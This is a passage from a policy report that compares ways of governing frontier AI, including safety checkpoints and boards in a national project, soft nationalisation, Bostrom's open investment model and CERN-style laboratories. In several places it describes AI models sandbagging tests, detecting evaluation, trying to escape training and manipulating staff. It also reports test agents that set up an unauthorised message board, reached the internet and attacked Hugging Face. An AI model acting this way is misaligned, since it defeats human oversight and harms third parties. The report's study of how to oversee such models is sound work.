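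| Board oversight | Approve or forbid the riskiest steps | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Check safety practices, and separately estimate the danger | Special inspectors general for particular federal programmes |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check compliance with a future treaty | US-Soviet tests of seismic monitoring in 1988 |
| Intelligence and scenario planning | Track rivals and prepare for crises | The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment |
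| Automated research plan | Limit how far AI may speed up AI research | None; OpenAI's abandoned Superalignment plan is an illustration |

Technical teams would have to report on a model at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter; whenever they increased its "effective compute" by a set factor; and whenever it showed a capability listed in advance. Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as well as raw computing power. Companies' safety policies already contained triggers of this kind when Hastings-Woodhouse wrote. OpenAI's applied at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. The project would set its reporting thresholds well below the level that would force a halt, so that leaders would have some warning.

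A team can report only what it finds, and a model might hide its abilities by deliberately performing badly on tests. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that some models can detect when they are being tested. She therefore wants checkpoints at which the project would need more than a clean test or an absence of reported problems to continue. These would come before pre-training, between pre-training and later training, before the project used the model internally, and before it gave the model access to new systems, data or computing resources.

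At each checkpoint the team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. The case would include an emergency plan. This approach follows nuclear regulation, as does Miotti's standard for companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. If the team could not make a convincing case, even if only because the science was too immature, the project would stop there.

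A board would judge these cases, and Congress would give the board's decisions legal force. This would make the board much stronger than its closest predecessors. The Manhattan Project's Interim Committee of 1945 only gave advice, and the four physicists who advised the committee were not full members. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can demand a response from the Department of Energy but cannot make the department accept its recommendations. Hastings-Woodhouse would borrow that board's appointment rules, under which the president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no party may hold more than three seats.

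The board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would be led by civilians and include technical experts who understand catastrophic AI risk. It would decide whether the project could train a large model at a new level of compute and whether it could use a model for particular kinds of research. Minor, reversible decisions would need a simple majority, and more serious ones would need a supermajority. The board would not decide how to use AI against an adversary or how to negotiate with one. She admits that these decisions are not fully separate from the board's own, since fear of a rival could make members more willing to accept a risk.

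The remaining features deal mostly with pressure to hurry. A separate team would estimate the probability of disaster at each checkpoint, so that the estimators were not also defending the project's choices. Analysts tracking China would also work apart from the builders, who might exaggerate a rival's progress. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a hard limit on how much automated research can speed up development, because if AI made development 30 times faster, human review might need at least 30 times as many hours to keep up. The verification team could work outside the secure core, perhaps at a national laboratory, because its inventions would be less sensitive and other countries could help with them.

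### One finding, from technician to decision

Suppose a technician notices that the project's largest model is trying to break out of its training environment, which Hastings-Woodhouse names as a reason to stop. The technician contacts a designated colleague, who halts the training, and nobody else's permission is needed. Senior staff fill this role on a rota and have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it has become persuasive enough to manipulate people.

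Within an hour, the technician might have to give a written justification to the internal compliance and risk-monitoring teams. If they found the threat credible, the justification would go within several more hours to the board and a named senior official in the executive branch. An urgent message could reach the president sooner through a version of CRITIC, the system that in its first year cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The president, acting alone, could also order a halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis. Because the data centre would have no outside network connection, that order would go through the same designated colleague.

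The technical team would then look for the cause. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against a rushed patch, which might only teach the model to hide the behaviour. If managers dismissed the concern, the technician could take it to a panel outside the chain of command, stay anonymous by using a representative, and appeal against the result.

To restart the run, the team would have to present a safety case to the board and win a supermajority, so the run would stay stopped by default. If a five-member board needed four votes, for instance, two doubtful members could keep the model switched off. If the board saw no safe way forward for some time, the scenario planners would have a procedure ready for telling China that the United States had paused, providing evidence of the danger if possible, and seeking a non-proliferation treaty.

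The design may be too slow for a sudden emergency. Hastings-Woodhouse cannot rule out an AI system improving itself drastically within hours or even minutes, in which case the first telephone call could come too late. The power to stop a run immediately also gives a saboteur a way to delay the project. She considers a milder rule, under which staff would request a pause and a team would quickly review it, but prefers to accept some sabotage because senior staff would have to approve any long stoppage.

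The larger difficulty, which Miotti conceded, is that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a project following her rules would therefore probably have to pause. The Commission, however, wanted a programme that would race to AGI. Congress could pass both her rules and the Commission's mandate, but it would have to choose between them at the first serious checkpoint.

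### The Genesis Mission

The US government already has an AI programme, the Genesis Mission, that officials compare to the Manhattan Project. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect its laboratories' supercomputers with the government's large scientific data sets. Researchers would use the resulting platform to train models for scientific work and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials.

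This is a programme for using AI in science, not the project that Aschenbrenner predicted or the Commission requested. The order does not make AGI the goal, merge the companies or restrict anyone else's training runs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined as partners but continue to build and sell their own frontier models. The platform might help a later government set up a central project, since the national laboratories have secure sites and long experience of secret work. But that project would still need the companies' researchers, far more chips and a new mandate.

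Official language has made the difference easy to miss. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), an essay in the national-security journal War on the Rocks. In a social media post quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, the Department of Energy called AI "the next Manhattan Project" and promised that the United States would win.

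### How far the Manhattan Project is a guide

The comparison fits the politics of a national project fairly well. After Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in August 1939, the government reacted slowly. Cirincione recounts in *History of the Nuclear World, Part I* that by the spring of 1940 the government's uranium committee had allocated only $6,000, for graphite that Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard needed for their experiments. The full effort began in late 1941. Aschenbrenner expects the government to be similarly slow to act on AI and then to rush.

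Britain and the United States pooled their resources for the wartime project under the Quebec Agreement, and promised not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. Aschenbrenner wants a similar alliance for superintelligence that includes Britain, Japan and South Korea. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that a US-led partnership of this kind could be more legitimate and more secure than a purely national project. The partnership would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries.

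The Manhattan Project is a less useful parallel for funding. At its peak it cost 0.4 per cent of US gross domestic product, a share equal to about $100 billion today. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* points out that investors have committed roughly this much each year to Stargate, a private data-centre programme. The need for funding on that scale is therefore a poor reason for the state to take over, at least until frontier development costs several times as much.

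Gibbons notes that the US president alone can order a nuclear launch, and that the head of an AI company can likewise decide to release a model that might harm millions. But voters elect presidents, Congress can impeach them, and officers can refuse their unlawful orders, whereas company leaders answer to investors. This difference supports Aschenbrenner's complaint about chief executives, but Gibbons instead calls for oversight and regulation of every organisation involved, which a government could provide without building AGI itself.

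Her second comparison concerns "surety", the Defense Department's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Governments guard their warheads, whereas AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. A national project could end that commercial pressure, but it would not necessarily be more cautious. Gibbons recalls that when Anthropic objected to uses of its models connected with autonomous weapons and surveillance, it lost a Defense Department contract and the department labelled it a "supply chain risk", a step the courts have found unlawful.

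State custody would also leave part of the surety problem unsolved, because AI agents, unlike warheads, can try to escape. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a sealed environment set up an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, found a way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soldiers guarding the site would not have stopped them, and a government laboratory that used the same methods would have to solve the same problem.

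The incident is also an early test of Aschenbrenner's forecast that alarming demonstrations, such as AI systems hacking critical targets on their own, would turn opinion in Washington towards a government project around 2026 or 2027. One such demonstration has now happened, yet the companies were still competing in November 2026. Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”. Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea*, a Romanian report on a Foreign Affairs analysis, offers a reason. Escapes from test environments have not yet caused large-scale damage, so they probably will not create the lasting political pressure that followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Aschenbrenner's forecast could still prove correct, since it also covers 2027.

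An AI project differs most from the Manhattan Project in the work itself. Physicists had established the main principles of fission before the Manhattan Project began, so its staff mostly faced problems of engineering and production. AI researchers have no comparable theory of intelligence. An AI project's goal is also less definite. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even a crude one transforms its position, while the strategic value of AI increases by degrees. If so, a government could race for years without reaching a point at which it had won.

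A government can also race because it overestimates its rival. Hitler decided against a full atomic programme in June 1942, but the Americans did not know this and kept racing him. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that better intelligence that year could have reduced the need for the American project, and that the Soviet Union could not have built its own bomb so quickly without American secrets to steal. Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing". Hastings-Woodhouse sees a smaller version of the same mistake in the panic over R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Commentators called it a "Sputnik moment", although later analysis suggested that its performance was predictable from existing trends.

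A final difference is that Roosevelt's officials created a new industry whose only customer was the state. Frontier AI already has owners and millions of users, and its products are useful in almost every part of the economy. A national project would have to take AI development away from the companies, or leave it with them and find another way to direct it.

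## Private companies under state direction

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, predicted that the US government would gain control of frontier AI without taking ownership of the companies, a process they called soft nationalisation. They expected the government to adopt one policy after another as its security worries grew, and to take over a company only as a last resort. They did not recommend this approach.

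They listed thirteen groups of levers, each with options ranging from fairly ordinary regulation to something close to state ownership. Seven of the groups appear below.

| Group | A mild option | A strong option | A precedent they cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Data on usage and incidents | Permanent government liaisons inside each company | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants |
| Management | Government advisers | Government choice of executives | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies, in 2008 |
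| Development | Reports of large training runs | A ban on runs above a threshold | The US moratorium on research that makes viruses more dangerous |
| Customers | Disclosure of major customers | A state agency as sole distributor | The Department of Energy's management of uranium |
| Compute | Reports of chips and cloud use | State ownership of major clusters | Export controls on AI chips |
| Staff | Security clearances | Government allocation of researchers | Travel restrictions in the Manhattan Project |
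| Ownership | A stake of 10 to 25 per cent | Full acquisition | Conrail, the railway company, in 1976 |

Cheng and Katzke gave several reasons for doubting that the government would merge the companies into one project. The industry had attracted more than $1 trillion of private money and involved tens of thousands of people. Google, Microsoft and Meta had built their long-term plans around their AI laboratories, so seizing even the laboratories alone would provoke a huge legal and political fight. American policymakers also tend to credit the country's lead to competition and would fear losing it. The most important reason is that the government could probably get what it wanted by less drastic means. Rules and contracts might be enough to keep the technology from China or to have models built for cyber defence.

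Their scenarios suggest how the levers might combine. In the mildest, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of top researchers, and the US government responds by restricting where such researchers may work and placing liaisons in the laboratories. In the most severe, set in 2035, a biotechnology start-up's AI makes it easy to design bioweapons. The government buys the company, bans similar research and licenses work in related fields, but does not take over the rest of the AI industry.

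One reader objected that these obstacles would hold only while officials saw AI as a normal technology, because a government badly frightened by superintelligence would get around the law and the cost. Cheng and Katzke replied that owning AI and controlling it are different things, and that officials might try milder measures for several years before they became so alarmed. Their answer is reasonable if concern rises slowly, but weaker for a sudden crisis. Their forecast is also hard to disprove, since almost any measure short of a takeover would fit it. A fairer test is whether the government's measures have become more binding over time.

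### What the US government did in 2026

In the year's most forceful measure, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which can shut a firm out of defence work, after the two disagreed over limits on the use of Anthropic's models. The courts found the label unlawful. The episode fits the forecast, because officials tried to change how a company's models could be used without owning any part of the company. But the state wanted fewer restrictions than the company did, so people who want state direction for the sake of safety cannot assume that the state will push for safety.

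Other measures were gentler. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that asked companies, which could refuse, to give the government 30 days to review advanced models before release, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. Trump had backed out of a reportedly stronger order a few weeks earlier.

In the same week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI firms. The firms would pay in shares to a public fund, which would give Americans dividends, votes and representation on company boards. Three days later, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already been privately pitching officials on a government stake.

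A government fund with about half of a company's votes could often choose its directors, although it might still be outvoted at Alphabet or Meta, whose founders hold shares with extra votes. A small stake would bring in money and some influence, but little power to stop a training run. Either holding would also give the government a financial interest in sales that it might need to restrict.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, objected that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. Lichtenberg warned that a government that bought new shares in OpenAI might in effect be bailing it out, because the company's internal documents had projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029. Sanders's tax would avoid this, because the public would pay nothing for its shares. Trump's idea had more precedent within his own administration, which by the Cato Institute's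 estimate already held stakes in roughly 20 companies, including the chipmaker Intel.

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They promised to introduce internal controls that track what their AI can do, set up teams to run those controls, work with independent auditors, and form an independent committee to supervise the teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). None of these four commitments involved public ownership. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according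 to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general and does not mean AI far beyond human ability, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. It reports to the president and his chief of staff. It will consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

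The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to recommend a role for the federal government. Under its charter, it must also review how the government learns of breaches and hacks, and suggest better responses "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The choice of leaders supports Cheng and Katzke's view that national security would lead the government to get involved. But the Force's announced duties don't give it the power to license a model or halt a training run, and Clayton's stated worry was that "the risk of not being first is high".

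The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Its remit protects American AI companies at least as much as it controls them. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the task force's main targets as foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies that use AI for fraud or other unlawful conduct. The task force will coordinate investigations and lawsuits, and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

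Members of the administration's AI task force met the accord's signatories on 3 December to set dates. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it will stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Force's report should arrive around the same time if its 120 days began with Trump's announcement.

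In early December 2026 the companies were still setting their own standards and hiring their own auditors, and the accord's published commitments gave no public body the power to refuse a release. Cheng and Katzke predicted that Washington would avoid a central project, and so far they have been right. Their prediction of rising government control has been less accurate, because the government has added offices and meetings faster than binding rules. But the government may have more influence than the formal rules give it. A company that has watched the Pentagon punish a competitor may not feel free to turn down a voluntary request. Another reader of Cheng and Katzke's article wondered whether a government could control a laboratory almost completely by such informal means. Courts and voters would find that kind of control much harder to check than an open takeover.

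China directs its private developers more firmly, though it too leaves most of them in private hands. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. A company whose service could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms with the internet regulator, and its models' output must uphold "core socialist values". State-backed investors have also taken stakes of about 1 per cent, which can carry a board seat, in units of ByteDance and Alibaba. The government also steers the industry through national plans, investment funds and pressure to buy Chinese chips. Within those limits, companies choose their own designs and compete hard on price. China has therefore gone further than the United States on both licensing and shareholding. But its rules deal mostly with political content, and its industrial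 policy aims mostly at self-reliance, so they offer little evidence on whether a state can contain a dangerous model by directing the company that built it.

### Open global investment

Cheng and Katzke describe what a government might do anyway, while Bostrom's "open global investment" model is an arrangement of companies, investors and governments that he thinks might be worth aiming for. He calls it "basically the status quo", or at least something the status quo already resembles. He is not strongly committed to the model, but wants it worked out in enough detail to compare it with the more radical schemes.

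His fullest example is a single listed American company, AGI Corp. People, pension funds and governments all over the world could buy its shares, including those in countries the United States regards as rivals. No one country could hold more than perhaps 20 per cent. The board would meet more often than most and have its own resources for internal oversight. Ideally, charities with a mission to benefit humanity would own a significant part of the company.

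Different classes of shares would separate profit from voting power. In Bostrom's illustration, every share earns the same profit, but a class A share carries one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares, but only citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI could buy class B or C. Founders and other key parties might receive class C shares. The US government could offer voting power as a reward for cooperation, for example to a country that agreed to restrict its chip exports.

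The same device could concentrate control. If one share in every hundred were class C and the rest were class A, the class C holders would receive 1 per cent of the profit but cast 1,000 of every 1,099 votes, or 91 per cent. Bostrom's numbers are only illustrations, and he says that both profits and votes should ideally be widely spread. But open shareholding does not guarantee that outcome, which depends on who gets the shares with extra votes.

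The host government could block a product, insist on vetting staff against espionage, or stop the development of more advanced models until the company met safety standards. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. To make the promise credible, the company could place some of its data centres and model weights abroad. Foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys and send regular signals that kept the American data centres running. If nine countries held keys and the centres needed at least four signals, any six countries could shut them down by withholding theirs.

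This part of the model conflicts with the politics of 2026. A 50 per cent tax payable in shares is the kind of measure Bostrom wants a government to rule out in advance. A stake bought at market price would fit his model, since he lists share purchases among the ways a government could help the company. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic would also worry investors in his model, because it showed that officials can damage a company without taking its shares.

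Bostrom's main argument for the model is that it would be easier to set up than the alternatives. Private investors and existing state funds could pay for AGI Corp, whereas a Manhattan Project or a CERN for AGI would need massive public funding. The company could start under ordinary corporate law and add treaty protection later, without waiting for the treaty that an international project would probably need. The people who now run and own AI companies would resist a project designed to replace them, but many could profit from AGI Corp. Wealthy and powerful shareholders at home and abroad would also have a personal reason to defend the company against seizure.

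Bostrom concedes that some countries might still prefer a partnership between governments, like Intelsat. It could seem more legitimate than an American corporation, and its profits need not be subject to American tax. China might also be more willing to close its own programmes for a joint project than for a company based in the United States. Bostrom replies that no such joint project is in sight, and that circumstances that made one possible might also make his own model possible.

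The claim is most convincing for the version of the model with several competing companies, because that version nearly exists. By the summer of 2026 SpaceX had listed its shares, and Anthropic followed in November, according to Zvi's newsletter *AI #195*. These listings gave ordinary investors more choice, but they did not bring the protection against expropriation or the votes for cooperating countries that Bostrom also wants. This version also leaves the companies racing. The single-company version would end the race among American companies, but it is much further off. The government would have to choose a winner, hinder its competitors and waive antitrust law, and rival powers would have to accept shares instead of programmes of their own. Bostrom admits that foreign participation today is nowhere near enough for that.

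He also uses the Gini coefficient to argue that his model is fairer than a national project. This measure of inequality runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans, 4.2 per cent of the world's population, had equal shares in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that it is between 0.90 and 0.92 for global share ownership. The gap is modest, and the comparison treats a share as a measure of influence as well as profit, which would be wrong if some shares carried 1,000 votes. A poor American who owns no shares might also do better from a national project. The stronger point is that a national project formally excludes almost 96 per cent of humanity.

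When Bostrom posted the paper online, a reader objected that it seemed to let companies do as they liked, and that it did not address a company using AGI to take over the world or an AI trying to do so on its own. Bostrom replied that an AI trying to seize power is a danger under all of these models. He said his model offers two vetoes against a dangerous release, because either the company or the host government can refuse, while a Manhattan Project has only one. He added that a government could watch AGI companies closely for signs of a power grab.

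Two vetoes are better than one only if the people who hold them are independent and well informed. A government that learned of a model at its release could not veto what the company had already done with it internally. Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to be too slow in a fast-moving crisis, so the company and the government would have to work very closely together, perhaps through regular task-force meetings or officials placed inside the company. That would keep the government informed but might make it less independent. The Super Intelligence Force has started slowly by the standard of such a crisis, since its first report may take four months and the accord's signatories met officials to set deadlines more than two months after signing.

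### The argument over full nationalisation

Some critics want the state to own the companies outright, including some outside the usual left-wing opponents of big business and national security circles. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said in June 2026 that he had spent six months warning other technology executives that nationalisation was coming.

In August, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan E. Sanders argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that frontier models cost a great deal to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors that are nearly as good. If investors decide that the companies can never make a lasting profit, they propose that the government take them over and preserve what is useful. Under their plan, research would move to public institutions like the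 national laboratories, and local or regional bodies would run the data centres under strict rules on charges, like those for water and electricity.

A market collapse would make it affordable to compensate shareholders for nationalisation, because shares in a failing company are cheap, but keeping staff would still be a problem. Schneier and Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied researchers leave, which would be a serious loss if private competitors survived. The collapse on which their proposal depends may also never happen. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic was on course for its first profitable quarter in mid-2026, with annualised revenue approaching $47 billion in May, though he called that profitability fragile.

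Their public laboratories would also have a different purpose from the national project Aschenbrenner predicted. Schneier and Sanders regard AGI as a fanciful goal and want public institutions to make AI useful, open and free of advertising. They would limit training according to its cost and public benefit. Someone who expects superintelligence soon would find little in the plan about containing it, and would worry about the openness.

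In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should confiscate AI without waiting for a crash and pay its owners nothing. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. He treats control of it as a question of sovereignty, because if the public does not control such a technology, its owners gain power over the public. He also attacks the companies' idea of regulation. By his account, a draft bill backed by Anthropic would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

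Ackerman's argument for public control applies whether or not the companies believe their own predictions of catastrophe. If the owners believe them, they are taking an intolerable risk with other people's lives, and if they don't, they are misleading investors. His legal proposal is much weaker. He would use the Defense Production Act, which no longer includes a power to requisition property, and the Constitution would still entitle the owners to compensation. He acknowledges that France paid huge sums for the industries it nationalised in the 1980s.

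The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both outright state ownership and softer forms through stakes and partnerships. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank, also opposes nationalisation. R Street expects that officials would favour particular firms and technical approaches, and that firms would focus on pleasing officials. It cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airlines' routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to reform the board, concluded that it was so attached to the existing airlines that only abolishing it would help passengers.

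That example shows how a regulator can come to protect an industry from competition. It is less relevant to a regulator meant to prevent disasters, since a poor choice of airline routes could not threaten millions of people. R Street's better example is the Trump administration's use of its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government with similar rights over an AI company could press for changes to the model itself. R Street is most worried about free speech, because officials could influence the political answers a chatbot gives to millions of people.

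However, the Pentagon pressured Anthropic without owning any shares in it, so keeping the companies private does not protect them from political interference. R Street would answer that government ownership creates more opportunities to interfere. It suggests instead broad taxes and regulations that apply to everyone, which would give officials less room to reward friends and punish critics. Congress would have to pass most of these rules, and the White House has so far preferred voluntary promises from six companies.

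## A public international laboratory on the model of CERN

Governments could also own an AI laboratory together instead of directing private ones. The usual model is CERN, which twelve European states founded in 1954 because none could afford to match American particle accelerators on its own. It now has 25 member states, and scientists from dozens of other countries use its machines.

A Council of the member states governs CERN. Each state sends two delegates, normally an official and a scientist, but has one vote, so Germany, which pays about a fifth of the budget, has the same vote as Slovakia. Most decisions need a simple majority, but choosing a director-general needs two-thirds of the members and admitting a new member needs all of them. Contributions depend on national income and total more than a billion Swiss francs a year.

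CERN builds and runs the accelerators. Universities and research institutes design the detectors, pay much of the cost and analyse the data, so visiting researchers far outnumber CERN's own staff. CERN's founding convention bars military work and requires CERN to make its results available to everyone.

Some of this would work badly for an AI laboratory. CERN can safely publish the mass of a new particle, but publishing a better way to train AI could help anyone with enough chips build a dangerous model. CERN can also work slowly. Its Council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and the machine started up in 2008, whereas AI companies replace their best models within months. Popa-Fabre and colleagues cite CERN as a precedent for their partnership of bridge powers, but concede that such precedents would need major changes to work fast enough.

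### Three institutions under one name

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found no consistent view of what a CERN for AI would do or what form it would take, and sorted the ideas into five concepts. People use the name for at least three things: a shared computing centre, a joint laboratory for safety research, and a joint builder of frontier models.

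EU leaders have mostly used "CERN for AI" to mean a shared computing centre. In February 2025 the European Commission (2025) announced a fund for AI "gigafactories", very large data centres open to scientists and companies of all sizes, and called the scheme "akin to a CERN for AI". The head of the German AI Association had already asked for a European CERN for AI in 2021, when his association was worried about dependence on American models, according to The Decoder's *Europe's €200 billion AI bet signals a new era*. A shared computing centre resembles CERN quite closely, since both provide an expensive machine for users who bring their own projects. But it does little for safety unless its owners set conditions for using the computers, and the Commission wanted to let more companies develop very large models.

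Ho and colleagues modelled their joint safety laboratory, the AI Safety Project, on CERN. It would study the developers' models with a lot of compute, its own engineers and leading experts from around the world. Unlike CERN, it would not need to belong to governments. Ho and colleagues expect the US and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start it, and others to join later. It would publish its safety findings. Members could jointly own its commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply, which would give states a reason to join.

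Ho and colleagues see two main drawbacks to the project. First, it would draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the models. These researchers may do better work close to development, and a company that loses them has fewer people to notice a problem. Dual appointments would help. Second, anyone who studies a model closely could copy its weights, train an imitation on its outputs, or work out how the developer made it. Companies might therefore refuse access, and any access they gave could spread dangerous technology.

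Supporters of a CERN-style laboratory would address the access problem by restricting membership, dividing up sensitive information and matching access to the task. Researchers can test a model's behaviour through the interface that customers use. Those studying a model's internal workings need its weights, but they can often use an older and less sensitive model. An older model is less useful when the newest models behave in new ways. To find out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, researchers would have to study the models that did it.

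Ho and colleagues looked to other precedents for building and distributing advanced AI. Their Frontier AI Collaborative resembles Gavi, a public-private partnership that negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for low-income countries. It would aim to serve people whom companies neglect, for example by supporting their languages or charging lower prices. A more speculative aim would be to give a broad coalition powerful AI to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure or check compliance with AI rules.

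The Collaborative might help poor countries less than other forms of aid would, because they also lack the schools, infrastructure and local businesses needed to benefit from AI. And a system strong enough to defend against dangerous AI would be easy to misuse. Ho and colleagues suggest that the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admit only those that first accept safety rules.

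A safety laboratory could end up building advanced AI itself. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* describes an institute that would create AI people can trust. The same think tank says in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that the institute could also train large models like those on the market, which would give its researchers experience and have economic value. Training large models is a reasonable way to learn how to make them safe, but a laboratory that relied on income from its models would have some of the same commercial motives as a company.

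### A gradual merger

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI and was one of Ho's co-authors, has a more ambitious version. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage proposes that companies and countries gradually merge their frontier work into one civilian project. He says the phrase "CERN for AI" leaves most of the important choices open, including:

- what the project is for, which countries belong to it, and what states and companies gain by joining;
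- whether it is a government agency, a non-profit organisation or something else, and how it makes decisions;
- whether it starts from scratch or builds on existing companies, and whether it replaces their work or complements it;
- in what order it does things;
- who may sell the results.

His own plan has four stages. The members would first design highly secure chips and data centres. Next, they would pool their safety research, test one another's models and agree on rules for building more capable ones. They would only then combine compute, engineers and trade secrets to develop AI far beyond human ability. Finally, they would share the benefits through remote access, weaker models for use elsewhere, and perhaps published weights. Security comes first because thieves could otherwise steal everyone's best ideas from a single project.

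The project could start small. One company might commit 1 per cent of its compute, a competitor might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3 per cent. Members could also make pledges that take effect only when enough others have joined. Brundage wants the United States to lead, with early roles for its closest intelligence allies and for countries important to chip production, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. He thinks the project would soon have to address the question of Chinese membership.

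Brundage would keep the most capable AI in one organisation but spread control over it widely. Governments and the public would help set the rules for the AI's behaviour, and riskier decisions would need approval from more of them. He worries that under ordinary voting, a member with a secret AI programme could vote to slow the joint project while its own caught up, so he suggests that people chosen by lot make some of the decisions. CERN has not needed this precaution because its members are unlikely to be running rival colliders in secret.

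The plan also needs more secrecy than CERN does. Brundage wants the project to be open enough for outsiders to trust it, but he would test dividing its methods into compartments so that no leaker or defector could take them all. He admits that too many compartments might destroy that trust, in which case the project would have to rely on having more compute than anyone else.

He is unsure whether the laboratory should exclude military work, as CERN does, or allow defensive projects. He also does not explain how companies would make money from the shared technology. Shareholders would want to know that before their companies gave up even 1 per cent of their compute, let alone their trade secrets. He offers companies some reasons to join, including protection from harsher regulation or nationalisation, but these were probably not very pressing in late 2026, when the US government was asking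 the leading companies for voluntary promises.

### A partnership of bridge powers

Popa-Fabre and 28 co-authors, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, would start the laboratory without the United States or China. They argue that without such a laboratory, bridge powers must either depend on American or Chinese AI or avoid it and risk falling behind economically and militarily. If they depend on it, the supplier's government could copy their data, withhold the best models or cut off the service.

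Seven months after they published this argument, the US government provided an example. Anthropic had to block access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with a US order on national security grounds, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Vivatech* (2026). Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, explains that officials were worried about domestic cybersecurity and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. They did not seriously consider the effect on allies. Anthropic released newer versions to the public later that year, but a foreign ministry that had built a public service on Fable 5 would have had to replace it immediately.

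Popa-Fabre and colleagues compare their partnership with three other ways to get advanced AI:

| Option | Its attraction | Their main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Strong AI at a low initial cost | The supplier or its government can restrict access |
| Adopt open models | Low cost and more independence | They trail the frontier, and the gap could grow |
| Support national champions | Partial independence | Each country pays for similar infrastructure and still falls behind |

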